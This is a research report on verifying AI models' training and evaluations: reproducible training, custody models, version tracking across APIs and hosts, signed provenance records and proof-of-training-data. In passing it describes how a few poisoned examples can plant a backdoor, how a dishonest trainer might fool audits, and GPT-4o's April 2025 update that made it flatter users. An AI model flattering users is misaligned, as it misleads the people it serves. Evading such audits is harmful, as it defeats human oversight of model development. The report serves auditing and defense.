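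OPEN-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights, is a more recent counterexample. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every sum, of the training data and of the communication between machines. An auditor can replay any training step on an ordinary computer, which does in sequence what 48 GPUs did in parallel, and check that the result exactly matches the published one.

This made training about five times slower than with optimised standard software. Partly because of the slowdown, Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on about a tenth as much data as a comparable open model, which scores better on benchmarks. The replay also depends on Gensyn's proprietary software library, so auditors rely on a tool from the company they are checking.

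Replaying the whole training run on one machine would take too long, so one proposal is to divide the steps among many auditors. Gaps in coverage matter because a few bad training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. If auditors replay a random 1% of steps, they will miss a single falsified step 99% of the time. If *k* steps are falsified, they will catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is about 63% when *k* is 100.

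*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation. The trainer keeps a signed log containing hashes of the data and a fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, and the system replays a random sample of the updates. Each fingerprint is a projection of the weights onto a fixed set of random directions. Liu and Sharma prove that the fingerprint will almost certainly reveal a change to only a few weights, so a dishonest trainer would have to alter many at once to evade it.

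Their method slowed the training of a two-billion-parameter model by at most 19%. But the fast version relies on a disguised program running on the trainer's own machines, and they assume that the trainer cannot forge or modify it. Buyers therefore have to trust that program instead of the trainer's word.

Both projects involve models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Hatta thinks it is unrealistic at 2026 prices to require most developers to make a trillion-parameter model fully reproducible. He would start with small specialised models and let third parties rebuild only samples of a training run.

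### Which custody models make sense for AI?

Claims about test results can be checked without repeating the training. Testers need only the finished file, and its hash links their results to it however the laboratory made it. The table applies the six custody models to weights, datasets and compute. Certified weights have been tested, certified datasets have been screened against a stated standard, and certified compute has been used only for declared and approved jobs.

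| Custody model | Model weights | Datasets | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity preservation | Clear: the served file is the tested file | Clear: every record comes from one named, screened source | Clear: the job ran on one named cluster with a full account of its use |
| Segregation | Clear for a service that uses only tested snapshots, but not for a model merged from them | Clear: every source passed the screening | Clear: the job used only clusters that run approved jobs |
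| Controlled blending | Not clear: merging tested and untested weights makes a new model | Clear as a share of records, but not as a degree of safety | Clear as a share of the job's FLOP, but the rest remains unchecked |
| Mass balance | Not clear: copying leaves no fixed quantity to balance | Doubtful: records are countable, but a developer can reuse them without limit | Clear as a total, but it does not show which jobs had approval |
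| Controlled mass balance | Clear only for the baseline, such as a minimum test that every snapshot must pass | Clear for the baseline, such as no illegal material; doubtful for any further share | Clear for the baseline, such as declaring every job; volume accounts can cover a further attribute, such as clean electricity |
| Book and claim | Not clear: a certificate for one model says nothing about another | Not clear for safety, though certificate sales could fund screening elsewhere | Not clear for safety, though it can work for the electricity that the chips use |

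Identity preservation is easy and meaningful for model weights. A laboratory only has to publish a hash and a record of the rest of the configuration, then keep serving the same system, with no need for separate silos or trucks. A label such as "40% evaluated" would therefore be less clear and save almost no effort.

Percentages make more sense for datasets because people can count records, but they are easy to misread. A dataset that is 99% screened can still be unsafe, because a few examples in the remaining 1% may be enough to plant a backdoor. Amounts of compute can be added up much like amounts of grain.

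### What AI certifiers can still learn

Supporters of physical certification can reply that it also covers properties that nobody can see in the product. No test of a coffee bean shows what the farm paid its workers, so a certifier has to rely on records, inspections and independent auditors. *AI Certification* gives the example of ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, which certify how an organisation manages quality and its environmental impact. Neither standard depends on conserving a physical quantity. *AI Certification* suggests that benchmark tests could help verify some properties of AI systems, and development records could help verify others.

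Other sectors also offer lessons on running a scheme and getting companies to join. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a review by the UK government unit RTAU, found that effective schemes are transparent, adaptable and compatible with one another. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* points to computer security, where large companies began to demand independent security attestations from their suppliers, and the practice spread without regulators enforcing it. It also recommends setting different levels of evidence, as healthcare does, to give developers a reason to keep improving theirs.

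Thomas and colleagues suggest Fairtrade and the Rainforest Alliance as models for certifying AI supply chains, but they doubt that voluntary schemes will change companies that profit from bad practices. They want governments to provide incentives and enforcement. They also warn that AI supply chains are complicated even compared with those for digital hardware. Intel, for example, took more than four years to understand its own network of over 19,000 suppliers.

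These institutional lessons apply to AI, although volume accounts don't work for weights. Volume accounts also help catch the institutions' own mistakes, as Constant's sales figures could have done when inspectors missed his fraud. For AI weights, a hash provides a similar independent check on which file a laboratory tested. There is no equally easy way to check claims about how a large model was trained, so AI certifiers will have to rely more heavily on inspectors and signed records.

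## Can today's AI services be matched to their published evaluations?

Suppose a hospital uses a language model through an API, which lets its software send requests to the developer's servers. To learn whether the developer's safety report covers the system that answers those requests, the hospital has to link the model name in each response to the snapshot the developer tested and to the usage policy that applied to that snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall tried to do this for nine companies that sell access to their own models, but could not complete the link for any of them.

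### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions, which a single rater answered for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The questions cover how each company names versions, announces changes, retires models and reports safety tests, and whether outsiders can repeat its results or monitor its models. On most questions a yes earns one point, while a few numerical answers, such as the days of notice before a model's retirement, earn up to three. The maximum is 37 points, or 35 for Cohere and AI21, because two questions apply only to companies that also run a chatbot.

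The mean score was 16.4. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8, although Cohere's 22 was a slightly larger share of the points available to it. The totals don't reliably show whether evaluations match deployed systems, because a company can earn points for a changelog and a retirement policy without linking any test to a served model. The answers to individual questions are more useful.

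| What the rater looked for | Providers |
|---|---|
| Version or date identifiers in the API | 9 of 9 |
| Published safety metrics | 7 of 9 |
| Published safety comparisons between versions | 6 of 9 |
| A documented way to request one fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| An evaluation that names the fixed snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A usage policy tied to a particular version | 0 of 9 |
| A way for outsiders to link an API response to the evaluation of the served snapshot | 0 of 9 |

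Most of these companies test their models and publish the results. The zeros come from the lack of a link between those results and the service.

Anthropic earned the only point for naming the tested snapshot. Since its Claude 4.6 models, it has documented identifiers that each refer to one fixed snapshot, and it states in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. But some of the card's figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores among several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. This is a cautious way to report danger, but it means the card doesn't give the released model's own scores for those capabilities.

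Even a fixed identifier helps only customers who trust the provider, because the provider's own server sends the model name in an API response. Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to check that the weights, prompt and filters behind that name match the ones in the system card.

The scorecard has limits. A co-author later checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not rescore the companies, so we don't know how closely two raters would agree. Meta's API was partly behind a waiting list. A zero means that outsiders can't see the evidence, but the company might still keep perfect internal records. However, whenever all nine companies scored zero on a question, the team searched documentation, archived pages and software references for a counterexample, so those zeros are more convincing than the totals.

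### The GPT-5 system card

OpenAI documented GPT-5 more thoroughly than most companies document their models, but it does not specify in the system card which dated snapshot of the model produced the safety scores. The forty-page card gives separate scores for several variants and many categories of harmful content. The main variants are called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main in the card, while API customers can request snapshots with names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07.

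An auditor who bought access to gpt-5-2025-08-07, repeated one of the tests and got a lower score would not know whether she had tested the same system. A card written for the launch may well describe the launch snapshot, but developers sometimes test an earlier one, as Anthropic did with its cyber safeguards for Claude Opus 5.

OpenAI's usage policies apply to its whole service, so she also cannot tell which revision was in force for the system described in the card, or whether the same revision applies to the system she is using.

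### A fixed name for a changing model

DeepSeek has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024. Over nineteen months, the name referred to a series of models across ten documented releases, about one every two months. A hospital whose software requested deepseek-chat throughout that period would have switched models repeatedly without changing its code.

DeepSeek listed these updates in its release notes, so they were not silent in the strict sense. Anyone with an old test result for deepseek-chat can look up which release was current at the time, if the tester recorded the date. If the tester recorded only the name, the result could belong to any of the ten releases.

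Aliases, which are names that a provider redirects to newer models, are common. Google's cloud service and Anthropic document them, and the hosting company Groq automatically moves requests for some old names to newer models. Only two of the nine providers publish a central list of the snapshot that each alias currently refers to. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven companies with a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot is using.

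### The same model on different hosts

Many customers reach a model through a hosting company instead of its developer. The scorecard has four extra questions for hosts. Of the seven hosts in the sample, AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq and Replicate scored 3 out of 4, and Fireworks AI scored 2. With so few questions, hosts with similar scores can still differ greatly, and systems with the same model name can differ in several ways from host to host.

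Microsoft's Azure, for example, runs OpenAI's models by default with a content filter that OpenAI's API does not have. A refusal rate measured through OpenAI's API may therefore be lower than the rate on Azure, even if both companies use identical weights.

Numerical precision can differ too, and lower precision can change a model's answers. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI published the precision of each model. It serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format, while Groq serves the same model without disclosing the precision.

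Hosts also retire models on different dates. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere retired its command-r-03-2024 model in September 2025, and AWS kept it for another eleven months. These delays can help auditors, who can test the host's copy after the developer has removed its own. But customers cannot tell from a developer's retirement notice whether a model is still in use.

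### What a content hash can settle

Replicate labels its deployments with content hashes and lets customers use those hashes to send requests to older versions. If a tester publishes the hash of the version she tested with her results, a later user can request exactly that version. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at any other provider or host in their sample. They argue that Replicate's hashes and Together AI's precision labels prove that services can feasibly be linked to evaluations, and that such links are missing elsewhere because of what other companies choose to disclose.

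A commercial developer could publish a hash of its model's weights without giving away the model, because nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash. But a customer who only exchanges text with the service cannot compute the hash herself, so she relies on the host to report it honestly. The hash also identifies the deployed model without showing whether anyone tested it, unless the evaluation cites the same hash.

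A hash covers only what the host included when computing it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) records that Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. Anthropic announced the change, but a hash of the weights alone would have stayed the same. A hash of the weights, filters, prompts and serving software together would have changed, though it would also change after every minor software fix.

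### Hundreds of fingerprints for one model name

OpenAI has offered a system_fingerprint field, a short code that accompanies a response and, according to OpenAI, identifies the backend configuration that produced it. OpenAI advised developers to treat a change in this code as a sign that the underlying system had changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between 11 March and 10 May 2026, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent the same prompt in batches of 100 requests, from one account and one internet address in the United States. They fixed the random seed and set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Any variation in the codes therefore had to come from OpenAI's side.

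| Model name requested | Share of the most common code | Distinct codes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |

Researchers treat model names with dates as fixed snapshots, but these names also returned dozens of codes. This variation makes the codes unhelpful to an auditor. If she picks two gpt-4.1 responses from the study at random, the chance that their codes match is *p*₁² + *p*₂² + …, where *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of the different codes. That chance cannot exceed the largest share, 7.2%, so a rule of investigating whenever the code changed would raise an alarm at least 92% of the time.

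The codes did, however, carry some information about which snapshot had answered, although no single code could represent a snapshot. Of the 137 codes that appeared for gpt-4o, 121 also appeared for gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which fits OpenAI's documentation that gpt-4o was an alias for the August snapshot. The May and November snapshots shared no codes with any other name.

The results also do not prove that the models' behaviour changed. OpenAI has not published exactly what determines the code, and Ristea and Mavroudis compared the codes, not the answers. Two groups of servers with different hardware might return different codes but practically identical answers. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that dated names do not lead to a consistent serving configuration, which is reasonable if the configuration includes every detail of the hardware and software. But their own definition calls a name unstable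 only when the differences are material, and the codes cannot show whether they are.

OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that these changes can alter a model's output. So few changes could hardly explain 163 codes in two months, so most of the variation probably has a more routine cause. The question may soon stop mattering, because OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer Responses API.

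### One snapshot, tested a year apart

A more direct approach is to repeat a test on the same snapshot and compare the answers. Facchini did this with gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, one of the names in the fingerprint study. The model read a start-up pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same, while the founder's name and university varied. Facchini ran the test 5,400 times in September 2025 and again in September 2026, using the same prompts, byte for byte, in both months.

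In 2025, founders from elite universities received investments 0.47 standard deviations larger, and a year later the gap was 0.37. Over the same period, the advantage for French names over White American ones fell from 0.30 to zero. Taken together, the nine effects Facchini measured differed between the two years by more than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.005). In a third run five weeks later, the university gap was 0.38, so the model seemed fairly steady over short periods.

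The evidence for any single effect is weaker. None of the nine changes remained statistically significant in a stricter analysis that treated the 36 founder names as the sample and corrected for multiple comparisons. The 2025 run also did not store the model name returned with each response, so the evidence that this snapshot answered comes from the code that sent the requests. Even if the behaviour changed, the cause is unknown. OpenAI might have changed its servers or its default settings, or replaced the weights without changing the name.

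Ristea and Mavroudis found variation in the fingerprint codes but did not show that it affected the answers. Facchini's study adds evidence of different answers, although it could not trace them to a change in the system.

### What an unclear version costs

OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, which the company traced to training that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval. A study of how often GPT-4o challenged users' false beliefs could therefore have reached quite different conclusions depending on the week of testing.

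In this case the problem was obvious and OpenAI acknowledged it, so researchers with dated records could at least flag the results that might be affected. With a subtler change, they would have no such warning and would have to repeat the work or discard it. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that this matters most in areas such as mental health and AI misuse, where independent replication is an important safeguard.

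As a result, regulators may be unable to tell what went wrong or whether a company has fixed it. In the Grok case, one likely cause of the sexualised images was a change to the product, not necessarily to the model. Complaints began after Grok gained an "edit image" button just before Christmas 2025, according to *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*, a news agency story that the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 republished. If the weights stayed the same, a regulator who asked xAI only for the model version could get a correct answer and still not learn about the relevant change.

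Checking the fix is just as hard. A regulator would want to run the same requests on the configuration that produced the images and on its replacement, which requires identifying both and having access to them. Testing the current service can show that it now refuses those requests, but not that the announced fix is the reason or that every version of Grok received it.

In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) adds that the company offers Grok in three variants. The Digital Services Act requires the social network X to assess the risks of its own service and related systems. None of X's three published annual risk reports mentions Grok, although Vergnolle argues that the law required X to include it. So there is uncertainty about which product the company should have assessed, as well as about the version.

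The European Commission had still not decided the case when Vergnolle's article appeared on 3 December 2026. Vergnolle emphasises other difficulties, including what counts as a related system and pressure from the US government to relax enforcement, so the delay should not be blamed on the unclear version.

### What the contracts allow and promise

Outsiders could make up for some of the missing records by testing services themselves, but contracts may restrict this. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as limiting benchmarking. Cohere, which has one of the highest transparency scores, prohibits using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) restrict the use of their services to build competing products, in language that could plausibly cover benchmarking.

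The count of six therefore combines one explicit ban with five clauses that a company might or might not use against a safety researcher. Researchers routinely test these services. Facchini, for example, made 248,400 requests to models from five providers, including four of the six. A researcher who depends on access may still hesitate if the provider could withdraw it. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under a competing-product clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among its concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an academic. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking, alongside their triggers for re-evaluating a changed system.

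The contracts give customers little assurance that a tested model will remain available. Facchini read the terms and documentation of six companies in October 2026 and found no contract that guarantees a stable model or advance notice of changes to it. Four of the companies offer fixed versions, but only Anthropic promises without qualification that the model itself will stay the same. That promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. One person classified the documents, with help from a language model. Large customers may have negotiated better terms in private.

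Some companies promise notice before they retire a model, but only in documentation that they can edit. OpenAI and Mistral both state six months for generally available models, but in the two cases that Facchini could check, the notice was three months. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 on 14 January 2027. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the start-up test on that snapshot through OpenAI's API.

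As of December 2026, none of the nine providers appears to have responded publicly to the scorecard, and the redirecting of model names has continued. On 8 October, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. It announced this in its changelog, but the responses do not show the switch. In Facchini's test, the advantage for founders from elite universities was 0.41 standard deviations with the older model in September and 0.61 with the newer one in October.

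## How can records show what a model was made from and which tests it passed?

All nine companies in the Silent Updates Scorecard label their API models with versions or dates, but outsiders cannot trace a response back to an evaluation. Signed records could provide much of the information they need to do so. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), an industry guide, distinguishes three kinds of signed claim: that a model has a particular hash (integrity), that someone made it by a certain process from certain inputs (provenance), and that it has some property, such as a score on a test (property). To show that a model passed its tests, a laboratory needs an integrity claim and a property claim about the same file. It also needs a provenance claim to show what the model was made from.

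### A record for the March model

Suppose the laboratory that changed its model between March and May had kept records from the start. Before training, it would have hashed every data file, listed the hashes in a manifest, and hashed the manifest. This last hash would commit the laboratory to the whole dataset without revealing any of it. If someone later added, removed or edited a document, rebuilding the manifest and hashing it would give a result that didn't match the original hash.

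The laboratory then records the training job: the dataset's hash, the version of the training code, the settings, the random seeds, the type of hardware, and the hash of any earlier model the job started from. When training ends, the laboratory also hashes the weights. A large model consists of many files, so the Coalition for Secure AI recommends one signed manifest for all of them. Separate signatures would be harder to check, and the files could become mismatched.

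The laboratory should sign the weights as soon as training ends. If it waits until publication, an insider could alter them in the meantime, and the signature would cover the altered version. The coalition recommends signing again at publication to keep a record of both moments.

Next, the evaluation team tests the model and signs a record that contains the hash of the weights. It could look like this:

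| Field | Example value |
|---|---|
| Subject | March weights, hash 9f2c…e41 |
| Result | Passed |
| Passed tests | Harmful requests: at least 950 of 1,000 refused |
| Warned tests | None |
| Failed tests | None |
| Configuration | Hashes of the test questions, system prompt, filter and inference settings |
| URL | Address of the full report |
| Report hash | 41b7…0c9 |
| Previous record | Hash of the training record |
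| Signature | The evaluation team's, covering every field above |
| Added by the log | Entry number and time |

The result, the three lists of tests, the configuration and the URL are fields in the test-result format of in-toto, an open framework for signed claims about software. This example adds the report hash and the link to the previous record. No in-toto field is meant for a score, so the figure of 970 refusals would go in the full report. The report needs its own hash because the laboratory could otherwise replace it unnoticed at the same URL.

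Without the configuration field, the same record would seem to apply equally to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share their weights.

The laboratory then publishes the record in an append-only log, which accepts new entries but does not let anyone change or delete old ones. Such logs typically hash their entries in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, until a single root hash remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, makes it quick to prove that the log contains an entry. In a log with about a million entries (2²⁰), the proof needs only 20 hashes. If the laboratory rewrote its March record in May, the log would no longer match the root hash others had saved in March. The laboratory also could not easily show one record to a regulator and another to a customer, because both could look up the same entry.

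Before the May release, a program hashes the new weights and searches for an evaluation record with that hash. It finds only a training record from April, which lists the March weights and the new examples as inputs. The program can then block the release until someone repeats the tests or signs an argument that the April changes do not matter. If the laboratory had changed only the filter, the weights would match the evaluation record but the configuration would not.

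The coalition advises users to repeat the hash check just before loading a model into memory, since someone could tamper with the file after the download. In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif proposes extending the chain of hashes to each answer a running model gives. The draft is an individual's proposal, not a standard.

### What the existing tools record

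Most of the parts already exist. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) offers a program that signs models of any format and size. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe its signature file in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The file lists the hash of every file in the model and has one signature for the whole list. When they published the introduction in June 2025, the file format had a section for other information, but support for using that section was still to come. They planned to work with the Coalition for Secure AI on adding details such as the training data sources and the hardware.

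Developers traditionally have to guard a secret signing key for years, but Sigstore removes that need. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the training program can instead prove its identity to Sigstore and receive a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. A public log stores the signature and certificate, so users can still verify them after the certificate expires. A company can also watch the log for models that a rogue insider signs in its name.

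Signatures help people detect impostor models. In the 2023 PoisonGPT demonstration, researchers tampered with an open model and uploaded it under a name very similar to the original developer's. Google (2023) points out that if models were signed, such a copy would either fail the signature check or be traceable to whoever tampered with it. But a signature doesn't show other things about the model, such as how the developer made it.

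SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for recording how software was built. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) compares it with a bill of materials, which lists what is in the software, like the ingredients on a packet of food. Signed SLSA provenance also covers the tools and steps that produced the software, as a recipe would.

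AI bills of materials extend the ingredients list to models and datasets. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) explain in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that SPDX is gaining profiles for datasets, models and the relationships between them, while CycloneDX treats a model as a component with its own origin and licence. Both formats also have fields for performance metrics. However, an unsigned list is easy to edit, and C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* notes that SPDX 2.3 files have no signature.

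C2PA is a standard that news organisations and camera makers use to show where a photo came from and who edited it. A signed C2PA record for a model can list datasets and earlier models as "ingredients". A fine-tuned model's ingredients are the base model and the fine-tuning data. C2PA's guidance also suggests making a record for each checkpoint saved during training, so that users can trace later releases to a shared ancestor. The guidance doesn't include a field for test results. It mentions that developers may link a model card, which describes a model and often includes its test scores, but only under future guidance.

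| Tool | What it records about origin | Place for test results |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing | The signer and the hash of each file | None at launch; only a planned section for extra information |
| Sigstore | Who signed, and when | None of its own, but it can sign a record that contains them |
| SLSA | How someone built the artefact, and from what | None in the build record |
| in-toto | Any step in production | Yes, a format for test results |
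| SPDX and CycloneDX | Components, datasets and licences | Yes, for performance metrics |
| C2PA | Datasets, base models and checkpoints | Only through a linked model card |

A developer can combine these tools. For example, Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a model signature in which an in-toto statement holds the list of hashes, an envelope holds the statement and its signature, and a Sigstore bundle holds the envelope. A developer could package a test result in the same layers.

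Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto still fit AI poorly, because both assume that each product has a single parent, while a merged model has several, and that anyone can repeat the steps. Cesarano and Monperrus also want records to include policy decisions, such as the pass mark for a safety test. In the example, "Passed" depends on a threshold of 950 refusals that someone chose. If the laboratory lowered it to 850, a worse model could pass without any change to its training record.

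### A valid signature on a false statement

A signature shows who made a statement, not whether the statement is true. If the evaluation team measured 870 refusals but reported 970, every hash and signature would still be valid.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that users first decide whose claims to trust, then check the signatures. Users can stop trusting a signer who turns out to have made a false claim. This gives companies a reason to be honest, but only if false claims are discovered. Unlike a false hash, which is easy to catch, a false statement about training data might never be discovered.

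An honest signer can also sign something false by mistake. In early 2026, attackers got into the system that builds LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to language models, and published a version that stole passwords and keys. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, the compromised system produced valid signatures because it was the legitimate build system. They conclude that SLSA and in-toto move the need for trust from the artefact to whoever signs the record.

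Lying is harder when more than one party signs a record. UNTP recommends that both the farmer and the mill sign for a shipment of grain. Similarly, a laboratory could sign for the hash it sent to an outside evaluator, and the evaluator could sign for the hash it tested. The laboratory then couldn't claim that the evaluator had tested a different snapshot. Both could still lie together, as Randy Constant and his suppliers did.

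### Letting the hardware keep the record

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system that automates more of the record-keeping. The researchers work at Intel Labs and built a prototype on Intel processors. A small program runs alongside each stage of a model's development and hashes all of that stage's inputs and outputs. The stage runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the processor that can sign a statement of which code and data it loaded.

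At the end of a stage, Atlas writes a record in C2PA's format and signs it with a key from the TEE. The record includes the hash of each input's record, so each stage links to the ones before it. Atlas then stores the record in a modified version of Rekor, Sigstore's public log.

When a later stage needs a model or dataset, Atlas first verifies the signatures and compares the file's hash with the expected one. It then checks that the recorded software and hardware ran as expected. Finally, it follows the links back through earlier stages, as far as the user's policy requires. Atlas can also track evaluation results, so it could link a test report to the weights.

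Spoczynski and colleagues tested the prototype while fine-tuning BERT (a language model from 2018) and a model that ranks search results. The prototype added less than 8% to training time. They cut verification time by up to half by saving the results of earlier checks and running others in parallel. They call these measurements preliminary and plan more extensive tests.

The 8% figure may not apply to the largest models. Developers train those on thousands of GPUs, while the prototype uses a TEE in the main processor. Spoczynski and colleagues say that GPUs still had limited support for attestation, and they leave training across many machines to future work. Their security analysis assumes that the hardware has no known flaws and that whoever runs the log is honest. It excludes physical attacks on the machines. Even a perfect TEE would record the hash of a dataset poisoned before it arrived,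 without detecting the poisoning.

TEEs can also help with evaluations. Spoczynski and colleagues cite Laminator, which uses them to produce verifiable statements about a model's properties. If a safety test ran inside a TEE, the processor could sign the score along with the hashes of the model and the test. Readers would not have to trust the evaluation team to copy the score correctly, but they would still have to judge whether the test was good.

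### Repeating the work

An auditor who has the weights can check a test result more directly by repeating the test. They can confirm the weights' hash, load the recorded prompt and filter, and ask the same 1,000 questions. If the model refuses 970 on average and only chance in its answers varies between runs, two runs should rarely differ by more than about 15 refusals. If the auditor counts 870, either the record is wrong or the set-up differs.

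*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a check called proof-of-training-data, which takes far less computation than repeating the training. The developer gives a trusted verifier the dataset, the settings and a series of checkpoints, and the verifier tests whether training on that data could have produced those checkpoints. An earlier scheme, proof-of-learning, used similar evidence to show that someone had trained a model, but other researchers found ways to fake that evidence.

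One way to cheat is to train on forbidden data and then construct an innocent-looking dataset that seems to lead to the same weights. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues make the random seed depend on the data:

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*ₐ) ∘ *r*)

Here *H* is a hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the pieces of data, ∘ joins values end to end, and *r* is a random number that the developer chooses. The seed *s* sets the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. Changing one bit of one document changes the seed and produces a completely different order, which would no longer match the checkpoints.

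The verifier can also use the fact that models briefly memorize text they have just been trained on. Choi and colleagues measure this by taking the model's average prediction error on text it was not trained on and subtracting its error on a given piece of training text. In experiments with GPT-2, a small model with 124 million weights, this gap was on average largest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on the text. If a developer invents a checkpoint, this peak is missing. The verifier needs to test only about 1% of the data to check for the peak.

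If part of the run looks suspicious, the verifier retrains it from one checkpoint to the next. The result will not match exactly, because of rounding differences between runs. Choi and colleagues therefore accept a small error:

‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ‖ ÷ ½(‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖*W*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖) < *ε*

*W*ᵢ₋₁ and *W*ᵢ are the weights in the developer's two checkpoints, *Ŵ*ᵢ is the verifier's result, and ‖ ‖ measures the distance between two sets of weights. Suppose the weights moved 10 units in both runs and ended 0.3 units apart. The error is 0.3 ÷ 10, or 3%, which passes if the tolerance *ε* is 5%. Honest developers will fail if the tolerance is too low, but raising it gives a cheat more room to alter the weights.

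The new tests used about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting any retraining. The GPT-2 run had 18,000 steps and a checkpoint every 1,000, so retraining one segment between checkpoints would add about another 5.6%.

In these experiments, the checks caught several kinds of cheating. One was joining the start of one training run to the end of another, which causes a sudden jump in the weights. Another was secretly adding data to one segment. Adding 5% computer code to ordinary web text made the weights move unusually far, and retraining the segment confirmed the mismatch.

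Choi and colleagues say their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments and cannot yet detect backdoors or copyright violations. A developer might also hide a change by using a lower learning rate than it reports, which makes each update smaller. These gaps are serious for safety because a short fine-tune can remove a model's refusals. The method is more useful for checking most of the training data than for ruling out a small dangerous addition.

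The method also does not work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the developer cannot commit to data that does not exist yet. Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training leading models. The verifier also needs similar hardware and access to the developer's weights, code and data, which are usually secret. Choi and colleagues present their method as an opening proposal and do not claim to have proved it secure.

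Later projects have addressed some of these problems. OPEN-1B's exact replay removes the need for a noise tolerance, and *Training Witnesses* records a fingerprint of every update instead of relying on occasional checkpoints. Cesarano and Monperrus found that, as of April 2026, neither statistical checks on repeated training nor hardware attestation existed at the scale of the largest training runs.

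### How complete the records are

In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The researchers recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. But according to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could produce a full list of those models, because no software linked the dataset to everything developers had made from it.

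Most public models still lack the information such a list would need. In August 2025, Jewitt and colleagues collected the descriptions of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Only 7.1% of the descriptions named any training dataset, and 29.6% named the earlier model that the described one came from.

Many of those models are experiments that hardly anyone uses, so Jewitt and colleagues looked more closely at models that at least one user had liked, together with their ancestors. They could link 39,942 of these 152,246 models, or about 26%, to an identifiable dataset. The dataset names developers gave were often incomplete, for example because they left out the organisation that published the dataset, so the team had to look them up on the site. It could match 10,193 of the 12,514 different names to a dataset there. A hash would at least have let someone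 with a copy of the dataset confirm the match.

The team then traced 124,278 chains, each leading from a dataset to a model to an application. They audited whether licence documents were present and survived along the chain, but did not look for safety evaluations or cryptographic signatures.

Most of the audit used the 28,724 chains in which every part had one of three common open-source licences. These licences let people reuse the work if they keep the licence text and copyright notice. Only 2.3% of the datasets and 3.2% of the models included both documents, compared with 74.2% of the applications. Large organisations did no better, with both documents present in seven of 462 datasets and models from 15 well-known publishers.

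Existing notices often disappeared at the next step. Of 58 links from a properly documented dataset to a model, 16 kept the dataset's copyright notice. Of 2,104 links from a properly documented model to an application, 121 kept the model's notice. *Permissive-Washing* covers only traceable projects, and others may keep better or worse records. A newer study, *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), examines 232,270 chains in a similar way, but it also concerns licences.

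These results do not show how often evaluation records would survive, but they are discouraging. Developers can keep a copyright notice just by copying a short text, and the licence legally requires them to do so. An evaluation record is more complicated, and a developer who fine-tunes a model has little reason to advertise that the old tests may no longer apply.

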